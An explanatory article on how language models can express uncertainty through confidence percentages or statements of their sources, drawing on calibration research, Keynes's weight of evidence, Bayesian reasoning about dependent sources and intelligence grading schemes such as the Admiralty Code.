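# Confidence numbers and stated sources: two ways for language models to express uncertainty

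## What are the two ways of expressing uncertainty?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones, so readers can tell little from the wording alone about which to trust. Developers and researchers have tried two main remedies. The model can give a probability that its answer is correct, or it can describe the evidence behind the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study of how ordinary users judge chatbot answers, also distinguishes communicating confidence from providing sources.

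Suppose someone asks a model how many people in the United States get sick from contaminated food each year. It could answer "about 48 million" and add "85% confident", or give the same figure and add "I found this figure on two agency pages from this year; I did not find the original study".

If the confidence number in the first answer is accurate, a reader can expect answers like it to be right 17 times in 20. The reader can use this to compare the answer with others, or to decide that it is good enough for a conversation but not for a grant application. But the reader can't tell where the 48 million came from, or how close to 48 million the true figure must be for the answer to count as correct.

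The second answer gives no odds, but it names pages the reader can check. In 2024 the two pages might have been *Facts About Food Poisoning*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, and *Foodborne Diseases and Outbreaks*, which the Virginia Department of Health last updated that July. Both give the figure, but the Virginia page credits CDC for it, so it adds almost no further evidence. CDC's archived page *Burden of Foodborne Illness* traces the figure to 2011 estimates, which come from two studies. Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, put illnesses from 31 known pathogens at 9.4 million a year, and Scallan, Griffin and colleagues (2011), in a companion paper under the same title, put illnesses from "unspecified agents" at 38.4 million.

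So about four-fifths of the headline figure comes from the less certain part of the estimate. A letter in an exchange by Hedberg, Johnson and colleagues (2011) argued that this part was probably too high, because it didn't allow for how strongly norovirus seemed to affect the underlying population survey. No newer figure has replaced the old one. According to *Food Safety* (2025) from GAO, the US Congress's investigative office, CDC's latest estimate covers only six pathogens, which cause about 10 million cases.

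A reader can't learn any of this from the 85% figure, but can learn it from the second answer by tracing the sources it names. A reader who simply accepts "two agency pages from this year" will think the evidence is more recent and broader than it is.

The "85%" is a confidence number, which is the probability, usually given as a percentage, that a model assigns to its answer being correct. The remark about the agency pages is a provenance statement, which describes the evidence behind a claim, covering which sources there are, how many, how recent they are, and whether the model looked the claim up or recalled it. People who build knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as linked statements, use "provenance" in a similar sense. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) defines it as the annotations that record who asserted a statement, from which source, when, how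 and under what conditions.

In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) reviewed practice in fields from forensics to climate science. They separated direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the knowledge behind it. In a criminal trial, the probability of guilt is direct uncertainty, while doubts about a forensic expert's competence or possible contamination of a DNA sample are indirect. A confidence number expresses direct uncertainty. A stated source, such as "one survey, from 2011", helps the reader judge indirect uncertainty but doesn't quite express it, as "low-quality evidence" would.

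In a December 2017 guide for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser recommended that writers do both, indicating how confident they are in each major claim and, separately, what kind of support they have for it. The kinds of support listed in the guide range from careful examination of studies, through shallow skimming, to a source the writer can no longer remember but thought trustworthy at the time. A language model working without a search tool is usually in a position close to the last of these.

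### How a model comes by a claim

Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts its training text well. The finished model does not include the text itself, and OpenAI's *approach to data and ai* describes the model as having no continuing access to the data it learned from. A recalled claim is one the model produces from its weights, without a document to consult. A chatbot without search may well give the 48 million figure because so many web pages repeat it, but it cannot open any of those pages or check their dates.

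This kind of recall is more reliable for some facts than for others. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) notes that a model can reliably produce a fact only if training presented it in diverse forms, and that a model trained on "A is B" does not automatically answer the reverse question, "B is A". The paper treats both as limits on storing knowledge in weights at all. On that account, a model is more likely to correctly recall a figure that hundreds of sites have reworded than one that appeared in a single report.

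A model can also take a claim from text it fetches or is given during the conversation, such as pages from a search tool or a report the user pastes in. This is called a retrieved claim. The model processes the text together with the question. According to *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026), it encodes the text into temporary internal states, called activations, and uses them while it answers, without changing its weights.

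*Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a benchmark built on documents that change over the years, turns the distinction into three test conditions. Write *f* for the model, *q* for the question and *a* for the answer:

- *a = f(q)*: the model sees only the question and must recall.
- *a = f(q, D)*: the model also sees *D*, the documents that the question was built from.
- *a = f(q, C)*: the model sees *C*, whatever a search returned, which in the main experiments meant the top ten results.

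The difference between *D* and *C* matters when a model states its source, because the model can truthfully say "I looked it up" even when its search returned the wrong pages.

A model can also reason from any of these materials. If it fetched the two 2011 studies and added 9.4 to 38.4, the total of 47.8 million would be its own inference, and an honest account would mention the addition as well as the studies. Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built a software layer that tags each claim as drawn from the weights, retrieved, inferred, or told to the system by the user. The software assigns the tag from its record of which path produced the claim; the model doesn't choose it. The layer then sets the wording from the tag and a confidence score. At high confidence, it asserts a retrieved claim outright but hedges an inferred one. At low confidence, it hedges a retrieved claim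 and declines to give a recalled one. In a test on a very small model, the tags did not bring the benefit that Cochinescu had specified in advance, so the scheme is more useful as a way to classify claims than as a proven design. Cochinescu also concedes that the line between recalled and inferred claims is blurry. A model asked how many Americans get food poisoning on an average day might remember the figure or divide an annual one by 365, and the answer would look the same.

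Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models often ignore supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in training. A chatbot could fetch a page with a revised estimate and still answer 48 million from its weights. "Retrieved" therefore has to mean that the claim came from the text, not only that the text was available.

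### The forms that confidence takes

A percentage is the most exact of the common ways to express uncertainty. Steyvers and Peters (2025) explain in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that researchers can ask the model to state a percentage, or compute one from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible output words. The two figures can differ, and chatbot users normally see only the stated one.

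Labels such as "high confidence" and "low confidence" are coarser than numbers. Warren and colleagues showed people mock-up chatbot screens with either labels or numbers, using 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. Readers can't tell where "high" begins unless someone publishes the cut-off. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this in its reports, where "likely" means a probability of 66 to 100%.

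Hedging words ("probably", "might") are even less precise, but closer to how people talk. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, prefer them to scores from 0 to 100 for that reason. They had people rate how much confidence a wide range of hedges conveys, and built a tool that converts hedges into scores. The tool can apply the same conversion throughout, while human readers each interpret hedges in their own way.

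Highlighting can show which part of an answer is uncertain. One of the eight people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed suggested that a chatbot could bold the parts that need checking. CDC's page gives 48 million illnesses, 128,000 hospitalisations and 3,000 deaths, and a single percentage for all three would not show which figure was least reliable. Quantities can also be given as a range. Van der Bles and colleagues cite India's 2014 tiger survey, which estimated the population at between 1,945 and 2,491. A range avoids the question of how close a round figure like 48 million must be to the true number to count as correct.

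A confidence number is the stated chance that an answer is right, but the word "confidence" can be understood in other ways. Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a sign that the system had already checked its work. Several switched between these interpretations within one interview.

### What a provenance statement contains

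*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a January 2015 directive for US intelligence analysts, lists factors to consider when describing a source, such as its accuracy, age, access to the information, expertise, motivation and possible bias. It directs analysts to cite the most original suitable source and encourages them to state which sources corroborate or conflict with one another. Most of this also applies to chatbots, but a chatbot should also state whether it retrieved a claim or recalled it.

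| Component | What the reader learns | In the food-poisoning example |
|---|---|---|
| Source count | How many sources carry the claim | Two |
| Independence | Whether they obtained the information separately or repeat one origin | One origin: Virginia credits CDC |
| Quality | Expertise, method, possible bias | A national health agency; critics dispute the larger part of the estimate |
| Recency | Age of the page, and age of the data | A page updated in 2024, an estimate from 2011 |
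| Directness | Distance from the original research | CDC summarises its own studies; Virginia repeats CDC |
| Retrieved or recalled | Whether the claim came from text in view | Retrieved |

The model's one-line answer included the number of pages, their age, a hint of their quality in the word "agency", and the fact that the original study was missing. It omitted the age of the data and whether the pages were independent, which would have changed the meaning of the count. A program can easily count pages and read their dates, but working out that two pages share an origin requires reading them, and for most claims nobody has done that in advance.

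Naming a source can also unintentionally lower a reader's confidence. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* points out that people rarely attribute claims they consider unproblematic, so an attribution often signals limited commitment to the claim. "Two agency pages say 48 million" sounds more guarded than "48 million", even though it is better supported.

Some phrases, most commonly "Most sources agree", look like statements of provenance but work as confidence labels. Warren and colleagues used several in their experiment, including "Plant experts agree" for high confidence and "not all the sources I checked agree" for low. They attached the same wording to right and wrong answers, so some participants read that experts agreed on the care of a snake plant, followed by the bad advice to water it every day. These phrases give no named source or count that a reader could look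 up. "Nine of the twelve pages I opened give this figure", with the pages listed, would be a provenance statement, because a reader could open the pages and check the claim.

Readers can also mistake a rating of the evidence for a probability. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes some substances as "probably carcinogenic to humans", which sounds like a probability, but Van der Bles and colleagues argue that it is closer to a rating of the evidence. Processed meat and cigarettes share the agency's top category because the evidence that each causes cancer is about equally persuasive, though the dangers differ greatly.

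### How to judge them

Researchers score confidence numbers on two properties. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. Of all the answers that a model marks 75%, three-quarters should be correct. Discrimination, which Steyvers and Peters call metacognitive sensitivity, is the degree to which right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can have either without the other. If it is right 70% of the time and marks every answer 70%, its calibration is perfect, but its numbers don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it marks every right answer 99% and every wrong one 95%, its discrimination is perfect, but it is far too confident in its wrong answers.

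Neither measure applies to a provenance statement, which is true or false in its particulars. There were two pages or there were not.

Both ways should help readers achieve appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns against measuring this by agreement alone, since people who accept everything from an accurate system will score well without judging any of its answers. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts the remedies for over-reliance into those that get users to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help users understand how reliable the system is. Provenance statements mostly do the first and confidence numbers the second, so provenance statements take more effort from the reader,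 who has to open the source page.

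## What does a number say that a source does not, and the reverse?

Two answers can carry the same probability but rest on very different amounts of evidence. The economist Keynes called this amount the "weight" of an argument in a 1921 chapter included in *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*. Relevant new evidence can raise or lower a probability, he wrote, but it always adds weight. In his example, one urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and another holds black and white balls in an unknown mix. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half from either urn, but for the second urn that figure comes from not knowing the mix.

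### The amount of evidence behind a probability

Coin tosses make weight easier to measure. Suppose a coin might have any degree of bias, with every degree equally likely at the start. After *k* heads in *n* tosses, the probability that the next toss lands heads is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

which is a rule that Laplace introduced in the 18th century. One head in two tosses gives 2/4, or 0.5. Twenty heads in forty tosses give 21/42, which is also 0.5. If the next toss lands heads, the first figure rises to 3/5, or 0.60, but the second only rises to 22/43, or 0.51. It would take eleven heads in a row to lift the second figure above 0.60. The rule even gives 0.5 before anyone has tossed the coin, so a bare "50%" is compatible with having no evidence.

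A model's confidence number has the same gap, since an "85%" could rest on one page or on thirty. If the reader then finds a page that disagrees, the number doesn't indicate how far to lower it, while a provenance statement gives at least a rough idea. Experiments would have to show whether a language model's own numbers respond to weight. Low numbers are ambiguous too, because a model that gives its answer 30% might have good evidence that the answer is wrong, or hardly any evidence either way. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that Keynes later made a similar distinction in a footnote to the *General Theory*, where he explained that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable" and referred readers back to the chapter on weight.

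Weight affects whether it is worth collecting more evidence, though Keynes doubted that it had much practical significance and could find no clear rule for when to stop. Suppose someone will bet on heads only if the probability is above 0.55. One more toss could change the decision after two tosses, but not after forty.

One way to show weight is to put a range around the number. For the coin, a 95% range for the unknown chance of heads runs from about 0.09 to 0.91 after two tosses, and from about 0.35 to 0.65 after forty. This doesn't always work, because new evidence can also widen a range. In one of Keynes's examples, a quantity could be anything from 5 to 9, with 5 the likeliest value. Further evidence then rules out 6 and 7, which leaves the remaining possibilities more spread out. *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018) reports that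 weight still has no generally accepted measure, and defends measuring it by how imprecise the probability is.

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, the psychologists Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguished the strength of evidence, which is how extreme it is, from its weight, which is how much of it there is and how credible it is. A glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate is high in strength and low in weight. Griffin and Tversky argued that people respond mostly to strength and too little to weight, so they are overconfident when strong evidence has little weight and underconfident when weak evidence has a lot of weight.

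*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), a report to the US Air Force, includes an early version of that paper with details of the experiments. In one, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time, without knowing which side. They saw various results and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. Each head multiplies the odds that it does by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. Five heads in five spins and 19 heads in 33 spins both give heads a lead of five, so the odds in both cases are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. The students' median answer was 92.5% for the five spins and 60% for the 33.

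In this experiment, one more head would raise the probability from 0.88 to 0.92 for either sample, because the coin can have only one of two known biases. Sample size affects how far to update only when the rate itself is unknown, as with Laplace's coin. The students' mistake may well carry over to provenance statements. A reader could find "All three pages I opened agree" more convincing than "19 of the 33 pages I opened agree, and the rest give other figures", even when the second is better evidence.

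### Uncertainty about the fact and about its evidence

Evidence also varies in quality, and doubt about its quality is called indirect uncertainty, to distinguish it from direct uncertainty about the fact itself. People usually express indirect uncertainty with caveats or a graded scale. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of GRADE, which rates medical evidence from "very low quality" to "high quality".

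A probability does not always show doubts about the evidence behind it. Van der Bles and colleagues describe someone who flips a coin and covers it without looking. The probability of heads is one half, unless the coin came from a trickster and might have two heads. If the person thinks there is a 10% chance of that, the probability of heads becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55, so the number reflects the doubt. But if the trickster is equally likely to have supplied a two-headed coin or a two-tailed one, at 5% each, the probability is 0.5 again. The person still has a doubt that turning the coin over would resolve, but the number is the same as for a coin that nobody suspects.

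Some medical reviews report both kinds of uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues quote a review from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, on whether immunotherapy after surgery or radiotherapy helps cancer patients live longer. The review estimated a 6% reduction in the risk of dying over a given period, with a 95% interval from a 17% reduction to a 6% increase. The review also rated the evidence "high-quality". So a reader learns that good studies found no clear benefit. If the same interval had come with a "very low quality" rating, the reader should have doubted the interval as well.

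Researchers can also convert indirect uncertainty into direct uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues describe work by Turner and others in which experts estimated how far the flaws in each study might have biased its result. Adding those estimates made the intervals wider. Van der Bles and colleagues write that the method shows promise but requires people to accept the experts' judgement. When a model lowers its percentage because its sources look weak, readers have to accept the same kind of judgement, usually without seeing it.

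### How sources become a probability

Bayes' rule gives the standard way to turn evidence into a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, where a probability of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a certain kind of web page would state a claim 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 4. A reader who starts at odds of 1 to 1 and finds the claim on one such page should move to 4 to 1.

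A second page multiplies the odds by 4 again only if its information is independent of the first page's. If it copied the first page, it would contain the same claim whether or not the claim was true, so its ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If there is an even chance that it copied the first page, its ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

| Evidence, starting from even odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
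| One page | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Two independent pages | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Two pages, the second a copy of the first | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Two pages, with an even chance that the second copied | 6 to 1 | 0.86 |
| Two independent pages in favour, and one equally good page against | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |

In the food-poisoning example, the Virginia page credited CDC for the figure of 48 million. With these ratios, a model that treated the two pages as independent would state 94% when it should state 80%. A reader could find the mistake by opening the Virginia page if the model named its sources, but not from the 94% alone.

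The conversion also hides differences that affect what to do next. Three rows of the table end at 0.80. If one page supports the claim and nobody has looked further, the obvious next step is to find another page. If two pages support it and one contradicts it, finding out why they disagree would be more useful. In Keynes's metaphor, probability measures the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight measures their sum.

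A reader may also disagree with the model about how reliable a source is. Someone who knows that a site is careless might give its page a ratio of 1.5, for a probability of 60%, while a specialist who knows that the site checks its figures might use 10, for 91%. Readers can start from different odds too. One who accepts the model's ratio of 4 but thought the claim had only a 10% chance of being true before seeing the page should end at 31%. Each of these readers can work out a probability from a provenance statement, but can't recover the ratio or the starting odds behind a bare "80%".

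A reader who sees only a number may also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a reader reaches 80% after reading the CDC's page, then asks a chatbot, which also reports 80%. Treating the chatbot as a second independent source would raise the reader's confidence to 94%. But if the chatbot relied on the same page, the reader has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%. The reader can tell that the evidence is the same if the chatbot names the page.

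All this assumes that readers can do the conversion, and there is evidence that they do it badly. Johnson (1974), in *The Effect of Data Source Reliability on Intuitive Inference*, tested 22 US Army enlisted men who had just trained to interpret images. In the simplest problems, someone had drawn a ball from one of two urns, and an agent who sometimes lied reported its colour. The men judged which urn the ball came from, and at what odds. The correct method allows for the chance that the agent had seen the other colour. If the agent reports correctly with probability *r*, then for each urn

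P(report of red) = *r* × P(red) + (1 − *r*) × P(blue)

In the most lopsided pair, one urn held 95 red balls and 5 blue, and the other held the reverse. A red ball seen directly favours the mostly red urn by 19 to 1. If an agent reports the red ball instead, the odds fall to about 6 to 1 when the agent is right 90% of the time, and to about 1.4 to 1 when the agent is right 60% of the time.

Twenty of the 21 men whose answers Johnson analysed described a simpler method, which was to work out the odds as if the report were true and then multiply them by the agent's reliability. For the 60% agent, this gives odds of 19 × 0.6, or 11.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.92 when the right answer is 0.59. The odds the men actually gave were often more cautious than the correct ones when the agent was reliable, but generally too high at the lowest reliability.

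Judging a doubtful web page involves the same step as the problems with urns and liars, though the settings are very different. When a model says "I found this on a forum", the reader has to decide how far to trust a forum post, and Johnson's results suggest that many readers would discount it too little. This favours confidence numbers, provided that the model is better than its readers at turning a source's reliability into a level of confidence.

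### Deciding whether to check

Readers often need to decide whether to use an answer as it stands or check it first. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *L* the loss if the reader uses a wrong answer, and *C* the cost of checking. If a check always catches an error, it is worth making when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *C*

Suppose someone wants to put the 48 million figure in a grant application. If it were wrong, they would spend 200 minutes on corrections and letters. Finding good evidence from scratch would take 10 minutes, but following a link to the right paragraph would take 2.

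| Confidence number | Expected loss without checking | Search from scratch (10 minutes) | Follow a link (2 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 30 minutes | Worth it | Worth it |
| 97% | 6 minutes | Not worth it | Worth it |
| 99.5% | 1 minute | Not worth it | Not worth it |

A confidence number helps the reader estimate the expected loss from an unchecked answer, and a good source makes the answer quicker to check. In this example, a reader who has to search from scratch should check any answer below 95%, and a reader with a link should check any answer below 99%. At 97%, the link reduces the time the reader can expect to lose from 6 minutes to 2. If a mistake in casual conversation would cause only 5 minutes of embarrassment, the expected loss at 85% is 45 seconds, so even following the link isn't worth it.

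In practice, checks miss some errors. Opening the Virginia page would reveal that a model had misquoted the figure, but not that the 2011 estimate behind it was too high. If a check catches only a quarter of errors, it prevents only a quarter of the expected loss. At 97% confidence, that is 1.5 minutes, which no longer justifies the 2 minutes the check takes. So a link to the original study can be more useful than a link to a page that repeats its estimate, even if the study takes longer to read.

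The calculation also depends on the number being accurate. If answers marked 97% are right only 80% of the time, the expected loss is 40 minutes rather than 6, and skipping the 10-minute search is a mistake. A reader who has only the source can't be misled by an inaccurate number, but has to guess *p*, and will probably check some answers that didn't need it and miss some that did.

### Why prefer a number?

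Confidence numbers put very different claims on one scale. A reader with time to check only one of two equally important claims can check the one marked 70% rather than the one marked 95%. Stated sources, such as "one agency page from 2024" and "three news articles from last week", are much harder to compare.

Numbers can also be combined. Suppose an answer contains ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and that errors in one have nothing to do with errors in another. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Many readers would be surprised that such an answer has a 40% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a list of ten sources would not tell them so. (In practice errors often go together, for example when several claims come from the same bad page, and then the calculation needs to know about the sources after all.)

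A probability is also useful when no source states the answer. If someone asks whether the CDC will publish a new total for food poisoning next year, a model can cite past announcements, but it still has to judge how likely a new total is, and a probability expresses that judgement. The same applies when a model works out an answer itself. It may take both inputs of a long calculation from published studies, but citing them doesn't show how likely the model is to have made a mistake. A reader can check the steps, though that may take longer than redoing the calculation.

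Recalled claims are a third case, and probably the most common. For a model without a search tool, "from training" is an accurate source statement, but it applies equally to the capital of France and the population of a small village. If the model's confidence numbers are accurate, 99% for the capital and 40% for the population would be far more useful to the reader.

### Why prefer a source?

Readers can check a stated source immediately. If a model's answer cites a CDC page for the figure of 48 million, the reader can find out whether the page gives that figure by opening it.

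Only a large collection of answers can show whether a model's probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 are accurate. Suppose a model gives 85% to a figure that turns out to be wrong. The model could still be perfectly calibrated, since 15% of the answers it gives 85% to should be wrong. If the figure turns out to be right, that doesn't show that 85% was correct either, because a model that should have said 60% would also have been right more often than not.

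In one such test from Tversky's report, 111 students gave probabilities for twelve events over the next two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would win or tie their next two games. Barely 60% of the predictions they held at about 75% came true, a gap that no single prediction could have revealed.

The collection of answers has to be quite large. Suppose a model's "85%" answers are right 80% of the time. Someone would have to check around 200 of them against the truth before the gap of five percentage points amounted to two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A developer can run a test of that size, but someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a week rarely can, and has to trust that the developer's results apply to their own kind of question.

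A single wrong answer can still be evidence of poor calibration if the stated confidence was extreme. A model that is right on only 80% of its "99%" answers is twenty times as likely to get one wrong as a well-calibrated model, so one such error is a good reason for suspicion. For answers marked 85%, a model that is right 80% of the time is only 1.3 times as likely to make an error as a well-calibrated one.

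A reader can confirm that a source makes a claim without learning whether the claim is true. CDC's page does give 48 million, for example, but critics think the larger part of the estimate was too high. Some statements about provenance are also hard to check. Confirming that two pages are independent may require tracing both to their origins. When a claim is attributed to the model's memory, there is no page to open, so the reader has to accept that attribution or look at a record of the model's searches, if the chatbot provides one.

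## What does intelligence analysis show about keeping sources and probability apart?

Since the Second World War, intelligence services have rated the reliability of a source separately from the truth of what it reports. The practice began when the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division devised a two-character grade for incoming information. American agencies later did something similar in their finished reports, separating how likely an event is from how well founded that estimate is. Both systems have been in use long enough for people to find their weaknesses.

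### The Admiralty Code

NATO's intelligence doctrine includes the Admiralty Code, which rates the source of each incoming report with a letter and its content with a number. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes the US Army's version, which uses "accuracy" where NATO now uses "credibility".

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
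|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A B2 report comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. An A5 report comes from a source with an excellent record but contradicts everything else the service knows, as when a trusted agent reports that a ship is in port and aerial photographs show it at sea. An E1 report comes from a known liar, but other sources confirm it.

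F is for sources that nobody has used before, and 6 is for information so new that there is nothing to compare it with. Neither is the worst grade. The NATO definitions that Dragos reproduces in *STANAG 2511* describe an A source as tried and trusted and a B source as successful in the past, so a new source can't get either. Most web pages that a chatbot finds would be F to the person reading the answer.

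The two characters correspond roughly to two terms in Bayes' rule. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosopher's critique of how agencies handle human informants, treats the number as the probability of the claim before the report arrived, and the letter as a measure of how strongly the report should change that probability. It faults the Code for listing the two values without combining them.

Some illustrative figures show why that matters. Suppose that "5" means a 10% chance before the report, and that an A source is 19 times as likely to make a report if it is true as if it is false. The odds then rise from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of 68%. Suppose also that "1" means 90%, and that an E source is equally likely to make a report whether it is true or false. An E1 report then stays at 90%, well above the A5 report.

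But a reader could also take the number as the grader's final verdict on the claim, with the source already considered. An A5 report would then have a 10% chance of being true. The Army manual that Samet used favours the first reading, because it defines accuracy as the probability that the reported fact is true given all *other* available information. However, a label like "improbable" sounds much more like a final verdict.

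NATO's criteria add to the confusion. A claim gets a 1 when a separate source confirms it, while grades 3 to 5 depend on how well it fits what the service already believed. *From Unreliable Sources* argues that independent confirmation is new evidence and should not be on the same scale as prior plausibility. In the paper's example, an informant who can't remember a seven-digit code guesses at it, and a second informant, who has had no contact with the first, guesses the same seven digits. Both sources are hopeless, but the chance of their matching by accident is one in ten million, so unless both were repeating some familiar number, such as a local taxi firm's, the code is almost certainly right. Grading each report E or F would not show this, because it depends on how the two reports relate to each other.

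### How graders use the Code

In practice, graders hardly separate the two scales. Samet describes a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied for a 1968 report. Fewer than half of the messages carried any grade. Of the graded messages, 87% had a letter and number of matching rank (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were graded B2.

Some matching makes sense, since good sources are right more often than bad ones. But if three-quarters of all graded reports are B2, the grade can't help an analyst choose among those reports. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, suggest that B2 is an "accountability sweet spot", a grade that lets an officer present a report as valuable without seeming gullible.

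Graders also find the number harder than the letter. In a follow-up by Baker and Mace, the letters chosen by officers on an intelligence course differed from the school's model answer about 15% of the time, and their numbers about 49%. Giving them a flow diagram of simple questions did not help.

Irwin and Mandel blame much of this on vague criteria. "Usually reliable" could describe a source that is right 60% of the time or one that is right 95% of the time. The NATO standard also doesn't cover whether the source saw the event or heard about it secondhand, or whether the source is competent to judge it. An agent might report accurately on troop movements and know nothing about missile fuel, but would get one letter for both under the Code. Irwin and Mandel conclude that such methods hide subjective judgement rather than guide it, and recommend replacing the all-purpose scales with flexible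 guidelines suited to the context.

A letter grade that records past performance can also be manipulated. *From Unreliable Sources* points out that an adversary can feed an intelligence service many true but trivial reports to build a source's reputation, then use that reputation to plant one damaging lie.

### How readers interpret the grades

Samet studied what the grades meant to the people who received them, using 37 Army captains near the end of their intelligence training. For each of 100 pairs of reports with different grades, the captains chose the report they thought was more likely to be true. They also gave a probability of truth to each letter, each number and each combination. They repeated both tasks two weeks later.

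About a quarter of the captains treated the two scales as independent, as the manual told them to. The rest assumed that a good letter went with a good number. The captains relied much more on the number than on the letter when judging how likely a report was to be true. Each captain's probabilities were fairly stable between sessions but varied widely from captain to captain, so an officer who wrote "C3" and one who read it could easily have had different probabilities in mind.

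Even a single captain's answers were not always consistent. A captain might choose an A3 report over a C1 report as more likely to be true, then give C1 the higher probability. In about a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted the choice or were tied, and nearly every captain was inconsistent at least some of the time.

Samet proposed replacing both characters with one number, the probability that the report is true, with the source's reliability already taken into account. That would have removed the guesswork about labels. But if an analyst later learned that a source was lying, they would have had no way to tell which reports to downgrade unless someone kept the source information elsewhere.

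A research team funded by Canada's Department of National Defence has since run larger experiments. The first had 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British). The second had 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States, few of whom had seen the scales before. The team combined three levels of source reliability (A, C and E) with three levels of credibility (1, 3 and 5). Each participant rated the four extreme combinations (A1, A5, E1 and E5) and two of the intermediate ones. Participants saw only the grades, not a report, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They answered every question twice, except the one on trustworthiness, so that the team could measure their consistency.

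Better letters and better numbers both raised every rating in both groups, by similar amounts overall. A good number raised ratings more when the source was also good. Readers therefore partly discounted "confirmed by other sources" when the report came from an unreliable source, which is a mistake if the confirmation is independent.

The team compared three pairs of reports in which one had the better source and the other had the more credible content (A5 against E1, A3 against C1, and C5 against E3). Analysts rated E1 information as slightly more accurate than A5, while the public showed no clear preference. The source mattered more for trustworthiness. Analysts rated the report with the better source as more trustworthy in all three pairs, and the public did so in two. The question was about the information, not the source, so the word "trustworthy" alone seems to have shifted attention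 to the source. Perceived accuracy was the only rating that consistently predicted whether participants said they would use the information.

The team also tested whether people read matching grades, such as A1, more consistently than mixed ones, such as A5. The results did not support this. In the new experiments, the analysts were *least* consistent on matching grades, and both groups had the lowest error on moderately mismatched grades such as A3. Two earlier experiments, with 57 analysts in total, had found that people read matching grades more consistently, which seemed plausible because the two parts of a matching grade don't have to be reconciled.

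Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Readers tend to rate matching grades such as A1 and E5 near the ends of the scale, where the older measure of error tended to give low scores whatever the reader did. The new measure penalises extreme ratings slightly. When the team applied it to the earlier data, the advantage of matching grades disappeared. Two other comparisons were fairer because they used grades whose ratings should all fall near the middle. C3 produced less error than E1, but the difference between C3 and A5 could have been due to chance. It is therefore still unclear whether a conflict between source and content makes readers less consistent.

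These readers saw only codes, so the results may not carry over to real reports. Still, the experiments give little reason to expect professionals to handle a two-part rating much better than other people. The analysts' results were close to the public's, even though 62% of the analysts already knew the scales.

### Likelihood and confidence in finished reports

The Admiralty Code is for raw information. When American analysts turn that information into a finished report, they follow two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, requires analysts to express likelihood in one of two sets of terms:

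| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Publishing the ranges doesn't guarantee that readers will use them. Wintle and colleagues tested the scheme in 2019 and found too little shared understanding for such important messages. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* re-analysed that study's data because defenders of the scheme might have called the original scoring too harsh.

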